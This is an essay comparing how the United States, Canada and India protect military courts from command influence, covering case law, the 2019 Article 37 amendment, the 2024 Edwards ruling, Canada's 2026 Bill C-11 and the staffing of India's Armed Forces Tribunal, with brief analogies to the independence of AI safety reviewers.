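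The trial judge had called Franklin "bombproof", reasoning that he was already on his way out and had nothing left to lose. The majority disagreed because the Secretary could still have removed Franklin at once, and Franklin knew better than any other commander how closely people were watching his decisions. Franklin insisted that nobody had influenced him, but told Boyce's lawyer it "would be foolish to say there is no appearance" of influence. His superiors could easily have avoided the problem by telling him to pass his pending cases to another commander. The court allowed a retrial because the influence had not harmed Boyce and letting him go free would have been a windfall.

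Judge Stucky objected in dissent that the test makes little sense, because observers who know everything would know that no actual influence occurred and would have nothing to doubt. This is a fair point against the wording, but someone who had read the whole file could still wonder what Franklin was thinking during those ten days. Judge Ryan, also dissenting, saw "monkey business aplenty" in the treatment of Franklin, but argued that the code forbids courts to overturn a conviction for an error that did not harm the defendant.

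The majority admitted that it could do nothing for defendants in other cases whose commanders had watched Franklin's career end.

### Dismissal with no retrial

The strongest remedy is dismissal "with prejudice", which bars the government from bringing the charge again. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ordered it in *United States v. Barry* (2018).

A military judge convicted Keith Barry, a senior chief in the navy's special forces, of sexually assaulting his girlfriend, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a dishonourable discharge. The convening authority, Rear Admiral Patrick Lorge, had to decide whether to approve the result. Lorge spent two and a half months reviewing the record and came to believe that Barry might be innocent. His legal adviser repeatedly told him not to overturn the conviction and reminded him of the political pressure over sexual assault.

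On 30 April 2015 Lorge discussed his doubts with Rear Admiral James Crawford, the navy's second most senior lawyer. Crawford either told him "not to put a target on his back" or said something that left the same impression. Lorge approved the conviction but attached a strange statement that no case had ever given him greater pause.

The appeals court affirmed the conviction in April 2017. Eight days later Lorge signed a sworn declaration that he would not have approved the conviction without the pressure he felt from senior leaders. The court then sent an air force judge to investigate. Crawford denied making the remark, and Lorge could not remember it. But Lorge had repeated it soon after the meeting to a more junior lawyer, who remembered it clearly because it had surprised him. Barry's case depended on both Lorge's declaration and that lawyer's memory.

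Three of the five judges found actual unlawful influence. They accepted that Crawford had not meant to interfere, but read Article 37 as covering unauthorised influence whatever its purpose. They also found it irrelevant that he had no command over Lorge. The majority chose dismissal because another review would only have prolonged the case, and because nobody could dictate a new convening authority's decision. The two dissenters agreed that the conviction could not stand, but denied that Crawford had broken Article 37. They would have had Lorge or his successor replace the approval with a disapproval.

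Dismissal protects the defendant but harms people who did nothing wrong, above all the woman who made the accusation. By then, Crawford had become the navy's top lawyer.

### Five reversals in seventeen months

Visger counts five sexual assault convictions that military appellate courts reversed over command influence between May 2017 and September 2018, including those in *Boyce*, *Schloff* and *Barry*. In a fourth case, *United States v. Riesbeck*, the Coast Guard tried a man for rape before a panel of seven. Five members were women, four of them trained as victim advocates, although women made up no more than a fifth of the people available to serve. The appeals court concluded that somebody had picked the members to get a conviction, and it barred a retrial. It was even more troubled by the failures of the lower courts, one of which had twice upheld the verdict.

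In the fifth case, *United States v. Commisso*, three of the ten court members had sat on a board that discussed every pending sexual assault case, and they failed to disclose this when the defence asked about prior knowledge. The court reversed because of their implied bias. It did not find that any superior had pressured them, so the case does not quite belong on the list.

Four or five reversals do not show how often command influence occurs, because nobody knows how many tainted convictions went unnoticed. And because appeals begin with a conviction, these courts hardly ever learn of a commander who pressed for an acquittal.

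### The 2019 amendment and the argument over prejudice

In December 2019 Congress added a material prejudice requirement to Article 37, so a court may overturn a verdict or sentence only if the violation harmed the defendant. The rule applies to influence that took place on or after 20 December 2019. *Article 37, Command Influence* (Farrell, 2020), a briefing from the army's law school, calls this the most significant change to the article and explains that damage to public confidence is no longer a ground for relief. Boyce would very likely lose his appeal under the new rule.

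The amendment also strengthened some protections. It added to the article the ban on deterring witnesses, which the courts had already developed. It protected preliminary hearing officers from coercion and gave victims' lawyers the protection against bad ratings that defence counsel already had. But Congress also added the words "attempt to" before "influence", which suggests that the influence must now be deliberate, so a careless remark like Crawford's might no longer break the rule.

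Marrazzo, in *Apparent Unlawful Command Influence*, argues that courts should require prejudice to the defendant before overturning a conviction for apparent influence. Article 37 never mentioned appearances, so the judges had created the doctrine of apparent influence themselves. Another article of the code already forbade them to overturn a conviction for a harmless error, and until *Boyce* their own precedents had looked for harm to the defendant. Marrazzo accepts that lost public trust is a real injury, but thinks a well-reasoned appeal opinion can repair it without a new trial for someone whose first trial was fair. This argument has some merit, particularly when a victim would have to testify again.

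The case against requiring proof of prejudice starts with the reasoning in *Boyce* that a trial which looks rigged damages confidence in every other court-martial. Prejudice is also the hardest part to prove, because it usually depends on what a commander would have decided without the pressure, and few admirals will swear, as Lorge did, that they gave in. And if reversal requires proof of harm, a Secretary who gets rid of an independent-minded general runs little risk of reversal in the cases that general handles next.

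The effect of the new text depends largely on who must prove harm. If the government must still prove beyond a reasonable doubt that there was none, defendants lose relief only in cases where the influence plainly changed nothing, but if defendants must prove harm, they have lost much of what *Biagase* gave them. Farrell reads the text as putting the burden on defendants, though the briefing ends with the question of how the courts will handle it. By 2022, according to Marrazzo, lower military courts were treating the *Boyce* standard as no longer valid, but the highest military court had not yet said so.

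The amendment limits what courts may do about a finished verdict or sentence. It does not appear to stop a trial judge from issuing orders like those in *Biagase*, or from moving a decision to another commander, as the judge did in Sinclair's case. These steps impose little burden and do not free anyone who is guilty, so they are probably the best use of a rule about appearances.

Courts can also still dismiss a case where the harm is clear. In *United States v. Negron* (2024), the Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals dismissed a case with prejudice because command influence had interfered with the defendant's right to a lawyer.

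### Bergdahl and the president's remarks

On 30 June 2009 Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl walked away from his post in Afghanistan. He wrongly believed that bad leaders might send his platoon on a suicide mission, and he meant to walk about twenty miles to a larger base and tell a general. The Taliban captured him and held him for five years, until the Obama administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for him. Other soldiers suffered severe injuries while searching for him.

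*United States v. Bergdahl* (2020), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, describes what politicians said about the case. By October 2015, an army hearing officer had recommended a lower-level court-martial with limited powers of punishment, but the convening authority had not yet decided. That month Senator John McCain, chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a reporter that the committee would have to hold a hearing if Bergdahl received no punishment. The convening authority then chose a general court-martial but denied that McCain had affected his decision. At campaign rallies, Donald Trump called Bergdahl a "dirty, rotten traitor" and mimed firing a rifle to show how the country used to deal with deserters.

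Trump was president by the time Bergdahl pleaded guilty to desertion and to misbehaviour before the enemy. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Appellate Court* (2020) recounts that a reporter asked Trump about the case during sentencing. Trump said he could not comment, and added, "But I think people have heard my comments in the past." The judge imposed a dishonourable discharge, a reduction in rank and a partial loss of pay for ten months, but no prison. Trump called the outcome a "complete and total disgrace" on Twitter.

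The appeals court first held that the rule covered both McCain and the president. McCain was covered because, as a retired naval officer, he was still subject to the military code, and the president was covered because he has the power to convene courts-martial. A senator who had never served could have made the same threat without breaking the rule. The court then found "some evidence" of unlawful influence by both men. It treated Trump's answer to the reporter as a sitting president's endorsement of what he had said as a candidate.

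Bergdahl still lost, by three votes to two. Because the remarks came before the 2019 amendment, the court applied the *Boyce* test. The majority thought that an informed observer would attribute the result to Bergdahl's guilty plea and to the offences, which could have brought a life sentence or death. He had also asked for the dishonourable discharge. The judge who spared him prison looked "notably impervious" to outside pressure. The two dissenters would have dismissed the charges with prejudice, arguing that the remarks had "corrupted the trial process beyond repair", whether or not the result would have been the same.

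The light sentence is good evidence that Trump did not get his way. But the majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Boyce*, where the evidence also made a trial almost certain and the court set aside the conviction anyway. Judge Ohlson wrote both majority opinions. Stucky, who had found the appearance test senseless in *Boyce*, was one of the two judges who thought that Bergdahl met it. Because the same judges can apply the test so differently, commanders and presidents have little warning of what would violate it.

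Bergdahl also complained that the trial judge had a conflict of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that the judge had been seeking a job at the Justice Department during the trial and had used his opinion in the case as a writing sample. That would be a conflict even if no superior had tried to influence the judge. The appeals court refused to reconsider its ruling but left Bergdahl free to file a separate petition.

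In 2023 a civilian federal court voided Bowe Bergdahl's conviction. Sampson (2026), in *Court overturns 2023 ruling that wiped Bowe Bergdahl’s conviction*, reports that a federal appeals court restored it on 1 September 2026. The three judges held that the civilian court had no jurisdiction because only the military justice system can reverse a court-martial. Their ruling concerns which courts may hear Bergdahl's complaints and leaves the divided 2020 decision in place.

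## Canada: from the Généreux ruling to the 2026 reform

An American defendant who alleges command influence must first produce some evidence of it, whereas a defendant in Canada can instead challenge how the court is set up. The Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal". If a court-martial does not meet this standard, its verdict cannot stand, even if its members behaved fairly.

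### Three conditions of independence

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Généreux* (1992). A five-member court-martial had convicted Corporal Michel Généreux of three drug offences and of being absent without leave. He argued that such a court was not independent. The question was whether an informed and reasonable person would perceive the tribunal as independent. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer wrote that a challenger "need not prove an actual lack of independence" (quoted in the case digest *Armed Forces*, 2018).

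Lamer found that the court-martial that tried Généreux failed all three conditions for judicial independence set out in *Valente*, a 1985 case about civilian judges. Security of tenure means that the executive cannot remove a judge at its discretion, whether the judge is appointed until retirement, for a fixed term or for a single task. Financial security means that the law sets a judge's pay and the executive cannot interfere with it. Institutional independence, which later judgments call administrative independence, means that judges control the decisions that most directly affect their work, such as who hears a case and when the court sits.

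The court-martial failed on tenure because the Judge Advocate General, an executive official, picked a judge advocate to preside over each trial, as Quimbee's *R. v. Généreux*, a summary for law students, explains. The same person could preside many times, so a judge advocate who wanted another case had a reason to please the official who assigned them. The court-martial failed on pay because the rules did not stop superiors from rating officers on their conduct at a court-martial, and ratings affected salaries. The United States had banned such ratings in 1968. The court-martial also failed on institutional independence because the convening authority decided when the court would sit, chose its members and appointed the prosecutor.

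Eight of the nine judges found the court-martial unconstitutional and ordered a new trial. Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé dissented. She thought that armed forces depend on the strictest discipline and that alleged breaches of it "need to be tried within the chain of command".

A test of a court's structure catches the unspoken influence that is hardest to prove in American courts, and it does not require junior officers to testify against senior ones. However, like the test in *Findlay* five years later, it can also condemn a court that treated the defendant fairly.

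The government had begun changing the rules before the Supreme Court ruled. In 1990 a lower appeal court struck down the Standing Court Martial, the most common type, in which a judge sits alone. Walker (1994), in *Military Justice*, credits that decision with triggering changes that created "the first truly independent military judiciary". The ruling in *Généreux* therefore condemned the rules as they stood before January 1991. Walker's praise was premature, because Canadians spent the next three decades arguing about what those judges still lacked.

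Lamer also allowed military judges to continue to be officers. He admitted that having officers as judges "detracts from the absolute independence and impartiality of such tribunals", but held that the Charter does not require absolute independence.

### Somalia and the end of the convening authority

In March 1993, Canadian soldiers on a mission in Somalia tortured a sixteen-year-old prisoner, Shidane Arone, to death. A public inquiry examined what the soldiers had done and how the chain of command had handled this and other incidents, and published its report, *Dishonoured Legacy*, in 1997. The affair exposed a weakness that *Généreux* had not dealt with. Commanders had a large say in whether their soldiers were investigated or charged, even when the facts were likely to embarrass the commanders.

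The same year, a group led by former chief justice Brian Dickson advised the government on military justice and military police. The group did not want to remove commanders' power to enforce discipline, which it called "a prime prerequisite for a competent and reliable military organization", but it insisted that military justice must fully respect the Charter.

In December 1998, Parliament abolished the convening authority and divided its job among three offices. A Director of Military Prosecutions decides which charges go to court-martial. A Director of Defence Counsel Services provides lawyers for the accused. A Court Martial Administrator, who works under the chief military judge, convenes the court and, if there is a panel, selects its members at random. American commanders still convene courts-martial, and Congress did not create special trial counsel until more than twenty years after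 Canada's reform.

The Judge Advocate General kept some control over prosecutions. The prosecution director works under the Judge Advocate General's supervision and can receive instructions even about a particular case, but the law generally requires such instructions to become public. This rule is simple, and it protects prosecutions fairly well because few officials want to explain publicly why they told a prosecutor to drop a case. A company could adopt a similar rule by requiring executives to put any instruction to a safety team about a particular model in writing, where the board can read it.

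### The fight over tenure

The 1998 law gave military judges five-year terms, which the government could renew. This seemed to satisfy *Généreux*, since Lamer had thought fixed terms acceptable as long as someone other than the Judge Advocate General made the appointment. But a judge nearing the end of a term has to think about renewal. In 2011, the Court Martial Appeal Court, a bench of civilian judges, held in *R. v. Leblanc* that renewable terms violated the Charter.

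Parliament responded by letting military judges serve until the age of 60. Eugene Fidell, an American expert on military justice, wrote that this "really fix[ed] things". The change came nineteen years after *Généreux* and corrected a last defect that the Supreme Court had not spotted. A safety reviewer on a renewable contract is in the position that the court condemned in *Leblanc*.

### An order about judges, and the trials it stopped

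Military judges could now stay until 60, but they were still officers who answered to superiors for their behaviour. In 2018 the chief military judge faced charges over an alleged personal relationship with a court reporter under his command. According to a Government of Canada review of military cases, prosecutors could not get a judge to try him and took the problem to the Federal Court. The case never came to trial, and he heard no cases in the two years before he reached retirement age.

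On 2 October 2019 the Chief of the Defence Staff, Canada's most senior officer, issued an order giving the Deputy Vice Chief of the Defence Staff the powers of a commanding officer over "any disciplinary matter involving a military judge". Six weeks later a defence lawyer used the order to challenge the independence of every military judge. According to the Court Martial that heard the challenge, the lawyer's client, Master Corporal Pett, was charged with ill-treating a subordinate by threatening to beat him up.

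The judge in Pett's case ruled that nobody in the chain of command could discipline a sitting military judge. Only the Military Judges Inquiry Committee, made up of three judges of the Court Martial Appeal Court, could deal with a judge's misconduct. The judge declared the relevant part of the order void. A second court-martial agreed, and others then went further by halting the trials before them.

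Judges stopped the cases of eight service members who later took part in *R. v. Edwards* (2024), an appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada. Leading Seaman Edwards was accused of using cocaine, Gunner Fontaine of trafficking in it, and three others of sexual assault. The Chief of the Defence Staff suspended the order, but a standing instruction about disciplining judges remained, so the judges kept halting trials. The dissenting judge counted fifteen reported cases, involving seventeen service members, in which courts-martial took the same view of military discipline for judges.

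This protest was unusual because the judges themselves said openly that they lacked enough independence, and they stopped work. They also had a personal stake in the question, since they were ruling on whether their own superiors could punish them.

The Court Martial Appeal Court reversed all eight decisions and ordered the trials to go ahead. It pointed out that the inquiry committee can only recommend that the government remove a judge, and cannot fine, demote or convict anyone. If the committee were the only body that could act, a judge who committed a military offence too minor to justify removal would escape punishment.

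### Why the Supreme Court accepted judges who are officers

On 26 April 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the appeals by six votes to one. Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the majority, agreed with the defendants that a soldier deserves as independent a judge as a civilian does, but he denied that only a civilian judge could be independent enough. Britain and New Zealand use civilian judges, and Canada's Parliament could do the same. The court had to decide only whether the Canadian design met the constitutional minimum, not whether a better one existed.

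Kasirer then went through the three conditions, and the defects identified in 1992 had all been corrected. On tenure, the federal cabinet appoints military judges and can remove them only for cause, after the inquiry committee recommends it. On pay, an independent committee reviews their salaries every four years, and no superior may write a report that affects a judge's pay, posting or promotion. On institutional independence, the chief military judge assigns the cases and may not give judges duties that conflict with judging.

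The defendants' remaining argument concerned military discipline. A court-martial could dismiss a judge from the forces, and the judge would then lose the officer's rank that the job requires. They argued that superiors could use this to remove judges they disliked. Kasirer answered that the law allows a judge to be removed only through the inquiry committee, and that no court-martial sentence could bypass it. He added that it would be unlawful to prosecute a judge as punishment for a ruling, or to give an order meant to interfere with one. Anyone laying a charge must first get legal advice, and the Director of Military Prosecutions must decide independently whether to proceed.

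He also saw good reasons for having officers as judges. A court-martial may have to sit in a war zone, where everyone, including the judge, must follow orders if the enemy attacks. Officers also understand why discipline matters. And every judge has loyalties, which the oath of office requires them to put aside.

The majority gave little weight to a 2021 review by Morris Fish, a retired Supreme Court judge, whose first recommendation was that military judges leave the armed forces. Junior members had told Fish they thought military judges went easier on senior officers. Kasirer replied that the review was about policy, that Fish had expressly taken no position on the constitutional question, and that the lower court had refused to admit the review as evidence. The majority also gave little weight to the military judges' own view that they lacked independence. Kasirer acknowledged that view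 in a single sentence, but gave more weight to how a reasonable and informed person would see the matter "realistically and practically".

### The dissent

Justice Andromache Karakatsanis agreed that a judge could also be an officer, that the three conditions had largely been met on paper, and that military judges should answer for military offences, but she objected to who held them to account. Civilian judges face the criminal law like everybody else, but for other misconduct they answer mainly to fellow judges. Military judges also answer to their superiors, for offences as vague as conduct "to the prejudice of good order and discipline". There are four ranks above theirs, and a conviction can bring dismissal or prison.

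She did not think the safeguards removed the danger. All judges take an oath, so if an oath were enough, no challenge based on institutional independence could succeed. A judge who feels compromised can step aside, but Canada had only three military judges in 2024, and whatever troubled one of them would probably trouble the others. The prosecution director works under the Judge Advocate General, a brigadier-general who outranks every military judge and advises the chain of command. Parliament had made things worse in 2019 by repealing the rule that kept judges out of summary hearings, in which a commanding officer without legal training decides on minor misconduct.

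Karakatsanis's best evidence was the case of the former chief military judge. Charges alone were enough to stop him hearing cases for two years, though he was never convicted or removed from office. Kasirer replied that another judge, not a commander, had decided to stop assigning him work. That is true, but a colleague could hardly have kept assigning him cases while he was awaiting trial, and whoever lays charges can count on this. There is no proof that anyone brought the charges to punish a ruling, but Karakatsanis did not need any, because the test since *Généreux* had been whether the structure looked independent.

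The dissenting judge in *R v Edwards* would have left judges in uniform and struck down the law only to the extent that it let military authorities discipline them. Like her, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which took part in the case, argued that judicial independence should never depend on presuming that the executive will behave well. Much of the majority's reasoning depends on that presumption. An order to a judge to convict would certainly be unlawful, but the judge would have to disobey a superior first and justify the refusal afterward. David and Fowler, in *R v Edwards and Independence of Canadian Military Judiciary*, described the ruling as one "that leaves us wanting more".

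Kasirer and Karakatsanis disagree partly about the imaginary observer, as the American judges did in *Boyce* and *Bergdahl*. Kasirer's observer reads the statute as a whole and trusts officials to follow it, while Karakatsanis's knows what happened to the last judge who faced charges. Her version is more useful for designing a review body, because the people under pressure will reason as her observer does.

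### What Parliament changed in 2026

By the time of the judgment, the government had proposed a reform, largely in response to another review. In May 2022 Louise Arbour, also a former Supreme Court judge, reported that the military's handling of sexual misconduct "has eroded trust and morale". People had told her they doubted the independence and competence of military justice in these cases. She recommended giving civilian authorities sole jurisdiction over Criminal Code sexual offences committed in Canada.

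The first bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Its successor, Bill C-11, passed the House of Commons by 198 votes to 140 on 25 May 2026, according to Parliament of Canada records, and became law on 18 June.

The largest change, which Arbour asked for, removes the power of courts-martial to try sexual offences under the Criminal Code allegedly committed in Canada, and the power of the armed forces to investigate them. Military courts keep their jurisdiction over sexual offences abroad. The two clauses removing these powers came into force in mid-August 2026, sixty days after royal assent, under the timetable in National Defence's *Government of Canada Strengthens Military Justice System Through Royal Assent* (2026). An independent review must follow within three years.

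The rest of the law takes effect on dates the cabinet sets by order, so royal assent alone did not bring the new appointment rules into force. Under those rules, the cabinet will appoint the chief prosecutor and the defence director to seven-year terms. It will also appoint the head of the military police, whose new title is Provost Marshal General.

The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the National Defence Act and other Acts* (2026) gives the head of the military police, the Provost Marshal General, less protection than the word "independence" in its summary suggests. The Provost Marshal General will answer to the defence minister instead of the generals, and the minister may issue only general instructions about police work. The cabinet must fill a vacancy within 120 days, so it cannot leave the post empty for years. But the appointment lasts at most four years and is "during pleasure",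 so the cabinet can end it early without having to show cause, which leaves the post exposed to politicians. Military judges have had better protection than this since 2011.

The act also lets more people complain of interference with the military police, and in some circumstances it requires police members to complain. This requirement could matter a good deal, because it gives an investigator who reports a colonel an excuse for what might otherwise look like disloyalty.

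The act changes less for military judges. It takes them out of summary hearings again, which meets one of Karakatsanis's objections, and widens the class of people who can become judges, but they remain liable to court-martial. Fish's first recommendation, that judges should leave the forces, is not among the eight that National Defence lists as implemented by the act. The department nevertheless considers all 48 of Arbour's recommendations "addressed".

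### Doubts about formal independence

In a *Written Submission* to a Senate committee, Rory Fowler (2026), a lawyer who writes widely on Canadian military law, attacked what he called the "myth of independence". He does not oppose independence as such, but thinks reformers should ask "From whom? To what extent?" before they legislate for it. He saw no evidence that the chain of command or the Judge Advocate General had improperly influenced the chief prosecutor. He thought the pressure came from ministers and the press, which appointment by the cabinet does not address.

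Fowler's main example is from November 2021, when the chief prosecutor and the head of the military police jointly announced that the military would stop investigating and prosecuting most sexual offences. He argues that they were following either an improper direction from the defence minister or the minister's public statements. He also describes a harassment case in which a military prosecutor decided in August 2018 not to proceed. The complainant protested to the Judge Advocate General, a new prosecutor took over, and the charge was reinstated by November. A court-martial later stopped the case because it had taken too long.

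Neither example proves as much as Fowler wants. A second prosecutor may have read the file differently, and a complainant should be able to ask for another look. Two officials may also agree with a minister's policy without fearing the minister. But he is right that the reform mostly guards against interference by generals. If ministers are the greater danger, letting the cabinet choose the chief prosecutor could make matters worse, although a seven-year term should help once the prosecutor is appointed.

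Fowler also asks why a system unfit to try sexual offences in Canada should be fit to try them abroad, or to try other crimes. The practical reason for trying them abroad is that civilian police and courts are seldom nearby. His wider objection is harder to dismiss. If commanders ignored or mishandled complaints, moving the trials elsewhere does not make them better leaders. They still decide on postings, promotions and places on courses, and can abuse those powers without being involved in a trial.

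The same problem affects defence lawyers. The new law gives their director a seven-year term, but this does not protect the lawyers who do most of the office's work. They are military legal officers on a posting, and Fowler points out that they depend on the Judge Advocate General and other senior legal officers for their next promotion, and may fear "veiled consequences" if they do their jobs too well.

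## India: an appeal tribunal tied to the defence ministry

Unlike Canada, which took courts-martial away from commanders, India left commanders in charge of them and, much later, added a tribunal to hear appeals. The tribunal's members are outside the chain of command, but the government is the opposing party in the cases they hear. It also sets their pay, supplies their staff and decides when to fill vacancies.

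### Verdicts that need a superior's approval

Indian soldiers stand trial under the Parliament of India's *Act No. 46 of 1950* (1950), usually known as the Army Act. A general court-martial has at least five officers and can pass any sentence the Act allows, including death. The central government, the Chief of the Army Staff or an officer with the chief's warrant can convene one. A district court-martial needs only three officers and cannot imprison anyone for more than two years. The convening officer may dissolve either court mid-trial if he thinks discipline requires it, and the accused can then be tried again.

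No finding or sentence of these courts is valid until a superior confirms it. The central government, or an officer it has authorised, confirms those of a general court-martial. Any officer who could convene a general court-martial can confirm those of a district court-martial. The officer who convenes a summary general court-martial, a three-officer court for use in the field, can also confirm its verdict, as the general did in Findlay's case.

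A confirming officer who dislikes a verdict or sentence can send it back once for revision. The officers who tried the case then meet again and hear more evidence if he tells them to. The Act makes no exception for acquittals, so officers who have acquitted a soldier may have to decide again, knowing that a superior disliked their first verdict. They can acquit him again, but the confirming officer can refuse to confirm the acquittal, which then has no legal force.

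The fastest trial is the summary court-martial, in which the commanding officer decides the case alone, with two other people attending. A commanding officer who is at least a lieutenant colonel can imprison a soldier for up to a year, and the sentence normally takes effect at once, without confirmation. A more senior officer receives the record afterwards and may set the result aside on its merits, but not on "merely technical grounds".

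### A soldier tried by the officer he had complained about

The Supreme Court of India's *Ranjit Thakur vs. Union of India and Ors* (1987) shows what a commanding officer could do with this power. Ranjit Thakur, a signalman, had complained directly to more senior officers of ill-treatment by his commanding officer. The commanding officer punished him with 28 days' rigorous imprisonment for breaking the rules on complaints. On 29 March 1985, Thakur was serving that sentence, handcuffed in a guardroom cell, when he allegedly disobeyed an order to eat his food.

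The next day the same commanding officer tried him by summary court-martial. According to the record, Thakur pleaded guilty. The officer sentenced him to a year's rigorous imprisonment, the longest term such a court can impose, dismissed him from the army and declared him unfit for any future civil employment. Thakur went straight to prison. A general rejected his petition in May, and the Patna High Court later dismissed his case without a full hearing. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in October 1987, he had served his full prison term.

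The Army Act requires commanding officers to refer an offence against themselves to a superior before trying it, unless the matter is urgent. But the orderly officer, not the commanding officer, had given the order to eat, so the rule would not obviously have stopped this trial.

The Supreme Court declared the trial void because of the risk of bias. It held that a judge should consider whether the person before him could reasonably fear that he was biased, rather than ask himself, however honestly, "Am I biased?" Thakur did not have to prove that his commanding officer was taking revenge, because the history between them was enough. The Court also found the punishment strikingly disproportionate. It accepted that a soldier who refuses food may be defying authority, but thought Thakur was perhaps expressing anguish at an unjust punishment. It ordered the army to reinstate him with all the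 pay and benefits he had lost.

The Court had also held that failing to ask Thakur whether he objected to being tried by any of the officers present was enough on its own to invalidate the trial. The government asked the judges to reconsider. In the Supreme Court of India's *Union Of India vs Ranjit Thakur* (1988), they agreed that the right to object does not apply to a summary court-martial, and deleted that part of the judgment. The government was right about the law, but the law is strange because a soldier facing five officers may object to any of them, while a soldier facing only one cannot object, even though a biased officer can do far more damage when nobody else has a vote.

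### The Supreme Court asks for an appeal

Thakur had to go to the Supreme Court because the Army Act offered him no court of appeal. The court had complained about this five years earlier, in *Lt. Col. Prithi Pal Singh Bedi vs. Union of India* (1982).

Bedi and two other officers were awaiting general courts-martial and objected to how the army had put the courts together. Army rules required members from different "corps" where practicable. The dispute was partly over whether "corps" meant an army corps, which contains several divisions, or a much smaller unit. All five members of Bedi's court came from a single division. The Supreme Court decided that a battalion or regiment counts as a corps, so officers from other regiments in the division satisfied the rule. It also decided that such a court could be called free from command influence.

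That conclusion is hard to accept, since officers in different regiments of one division still serve under the same general. The Court seemed uneasy too. At the end of the judgment, it quoted the American judge Hugo Black on how far court-martial members depend on the officer who appoints them. It added that nothing can remove the feeling of bias when judge and accused belong to the same strict hierarchy.

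The Court nevertheless dismissed all three petitions. India's constitution lets Parliament restrict or abolish soldiers' fundamental rights, so the officers could not challenge the Army Act with the kind of argument that won in Canada ten years later. The judges could only urge Parliament to act. They called the lack of even one appeal "a glaring lacuna" and the confirmation of verdicts "poor solace", and compared confirmation to an appeal from Caesar to Caesar's wife. They wanted at least one review by people from outside the military, and pointed to the appeal courts that Britain and the United States had created three decades earlier. They also objected that courts-martial gave no reasons for their decisions, even for death sentences.

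Parliament took 25 years to respond. One of its committees asked for an independent tribunal in 1992, and *The Armed Forces Tribunal Act, 2007* created one. In *OA 471 of 2010 Ex Hav Parmeshwar*, the Armed Forces Tribunal wrote that "the whole exercise started" with Bedi's case.

### What the tribunal can do

An ordinary bench of the tribunal has two members. The judicial member is a current or former High Court judge, and the administrative member is a retired officer who held at least a major general's rank. The Supreme Court had asked for reviewers from outside the military, but Parliament gave half the seats to retired officers. These officers know how an army works and no longer have a superior to please, but a low-ranking soldier appealing against a senior officer might still prefer two judges. If the two members disagree, the case goes to the chairperson, who must be a retired Supreme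 Court judge or High Court chief justice.

The tribunal has much stronger powers than a confirming officer. It can hear new evidence, grant bail and overturn a conviction that is legally unsustainable "due to any reason whatsoever". It can also reduce a sentence, or increase one after hearing the soldier, which may discourage weak appeals. It also decides disputes over pay, pensions, promotion and dismissal.

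Parliament excluded transfers and postings from the tribunal's jurisdiction over service disputes. This is sensible, since an army could not function if every unwelcome posting led to a hearing. But a commander can still punish a soldier for complaining by sending him somewhere unpleasant, and the soldier cannot challenge the posting before the tribunal. A company leaves the same gap if it protects its safety testers from dismissal but lets managers reassign them at will.

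Enforcement is another weak point. Under the *Armed Forces Tribunal Act, 2007*, the tribunal can imprison people for up to three years for insulting or threatening it or disrupting its hearings, but the section on contempt does not mention people who ignore its orders. The Act says an order is final and "shall be executed accordingly", but does not specify what happens if the ministry fails to carry it out. A soldier who wins a pension case against the ministry may therefore still need its cooperation to receive the pension.

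Appeals from the tribunal are also limited. Except in contempt cases, a party needs permission to appeal to the Supreme Court. The tribunal must certify that the case raises a point of law of general public importance, or the Supreme Court must decide that it ought to consider the point. A soldier who argues only that the tribunal misread the evidence will seldom meet this standard.

It was less clear whether soldiers could go to a High Court instead. According to the official reasons for the 2007 law, the tribunal would replace every court except the Supreme Court, but the Act did not transfer the High Courts' constitutional powers of review. The Supreme Court considered how the two routes relate in *Union of India v. Major General Shri Kant Sharma* (2015). The Court has since restored the option of challenging the tribunal's decisions in the High Courts, according to iPleaders' *Armed Forces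 Tribunal Act*. This option matters a good deal to ordinary soldiers, because their cases rarely depend on a legal question of national importance.

### The opposing party supplies the staff

On paper, the tribunal's members had decent protection from the start. The president appointed them after consulting the Chief Justice of India, and could remove them only for proved misbehaviour or incapacity, after an inquiry by a sitting Supreme Court judge. The government could not cut a member's pay after appointment. These rules largely met two of Canada's three conditions of independence, those on tenure and pay.

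But members served four-year terms and could be reappointed, much like the arrangement a Canadian court struck down for military judges in 2011. Afterwards, they could move to another tribunal but could not take any other government job.

Institutional independence was weaker still. The central government decides how many members the tribunal has, what staff it needs and what everyone is paid. It also writes the rules for investigating members accused of misbehaviour. An official entry lists the *Armed Forces Tribunal Act* (2007) under the Ministry of Defence, whose decisions soldiers challenge before the tribunal. Critics object to this double role and have gone to court to have the tribunal moved to another ministry. A soldier could reasonably worry that members favour the ministry, although none of this proves that they do, and reasonable worry was enough to void Thakur's trial.

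The chairperson, a retired senior judge, rather than the ministry, assigns work to the benches and may transfer members between them. The Act does not require consent or reasons for a transfer. In 2023 the transfer of a judge from the Chandigarh bench led to a public dispute. A chairperson who has to cover empty seats needs some power to transfer members, but a transfer without reasons is as hard to interpret as Ansell's loss of rank in the American army. Requiring written reasons would take little effort and would help an honest chairperson most.

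Wankhade, in *3 Armed Forces Tribunal benches have zero members*, reports vacancy figures that the defence ministry gave Parliament on 24 July 2026. Twelve of the tribunal's 34 member posts were vacant, as were 205 of its 564 staff posts. Three of the eleven benches, at Srinagar, Jabalpur and Guwahati, had no members, and 22 of Guwahati's 34 staff posts were also vacant. The main bench in Delhi had all its members, but 38 of its 103 staff posts were vacant.

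Asaduddin Owaisi, the member of parliament who had requested the figures, also asked whether more than 35,000 cases were pending, and for how long. The ministry replied, "No sir", and gave no other number. Wankhade points out that the ministry could count vacancies down to individual posts, so it could presumably have counted the cases.

Vacancies weaken a tribunal even if nobody pressures its members. They may well result from neglect rather than hostility, since other Indian tribunals also have empty seats. The reason makes little difference to a soldier in Guwahati waiting for a decision on his dismissal.

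### Parliament and the Supreme Court fight over tenure

India's government and its Supreme Court have long been in conflict over the appointment and tenure of tribunal members. In cases brought by the Madras Bar Association, the Court set out standards in 2020 and again in July 2021, when it also struck down parts of a government ordinance. Parliament then passed the Tribunals Reforms Act 2021, which reproduced the provisions the Court had just rejected (Supreme Court Observer, *Supreme Court strikes down provisions of the Tribunals Reforms Act 2021*).

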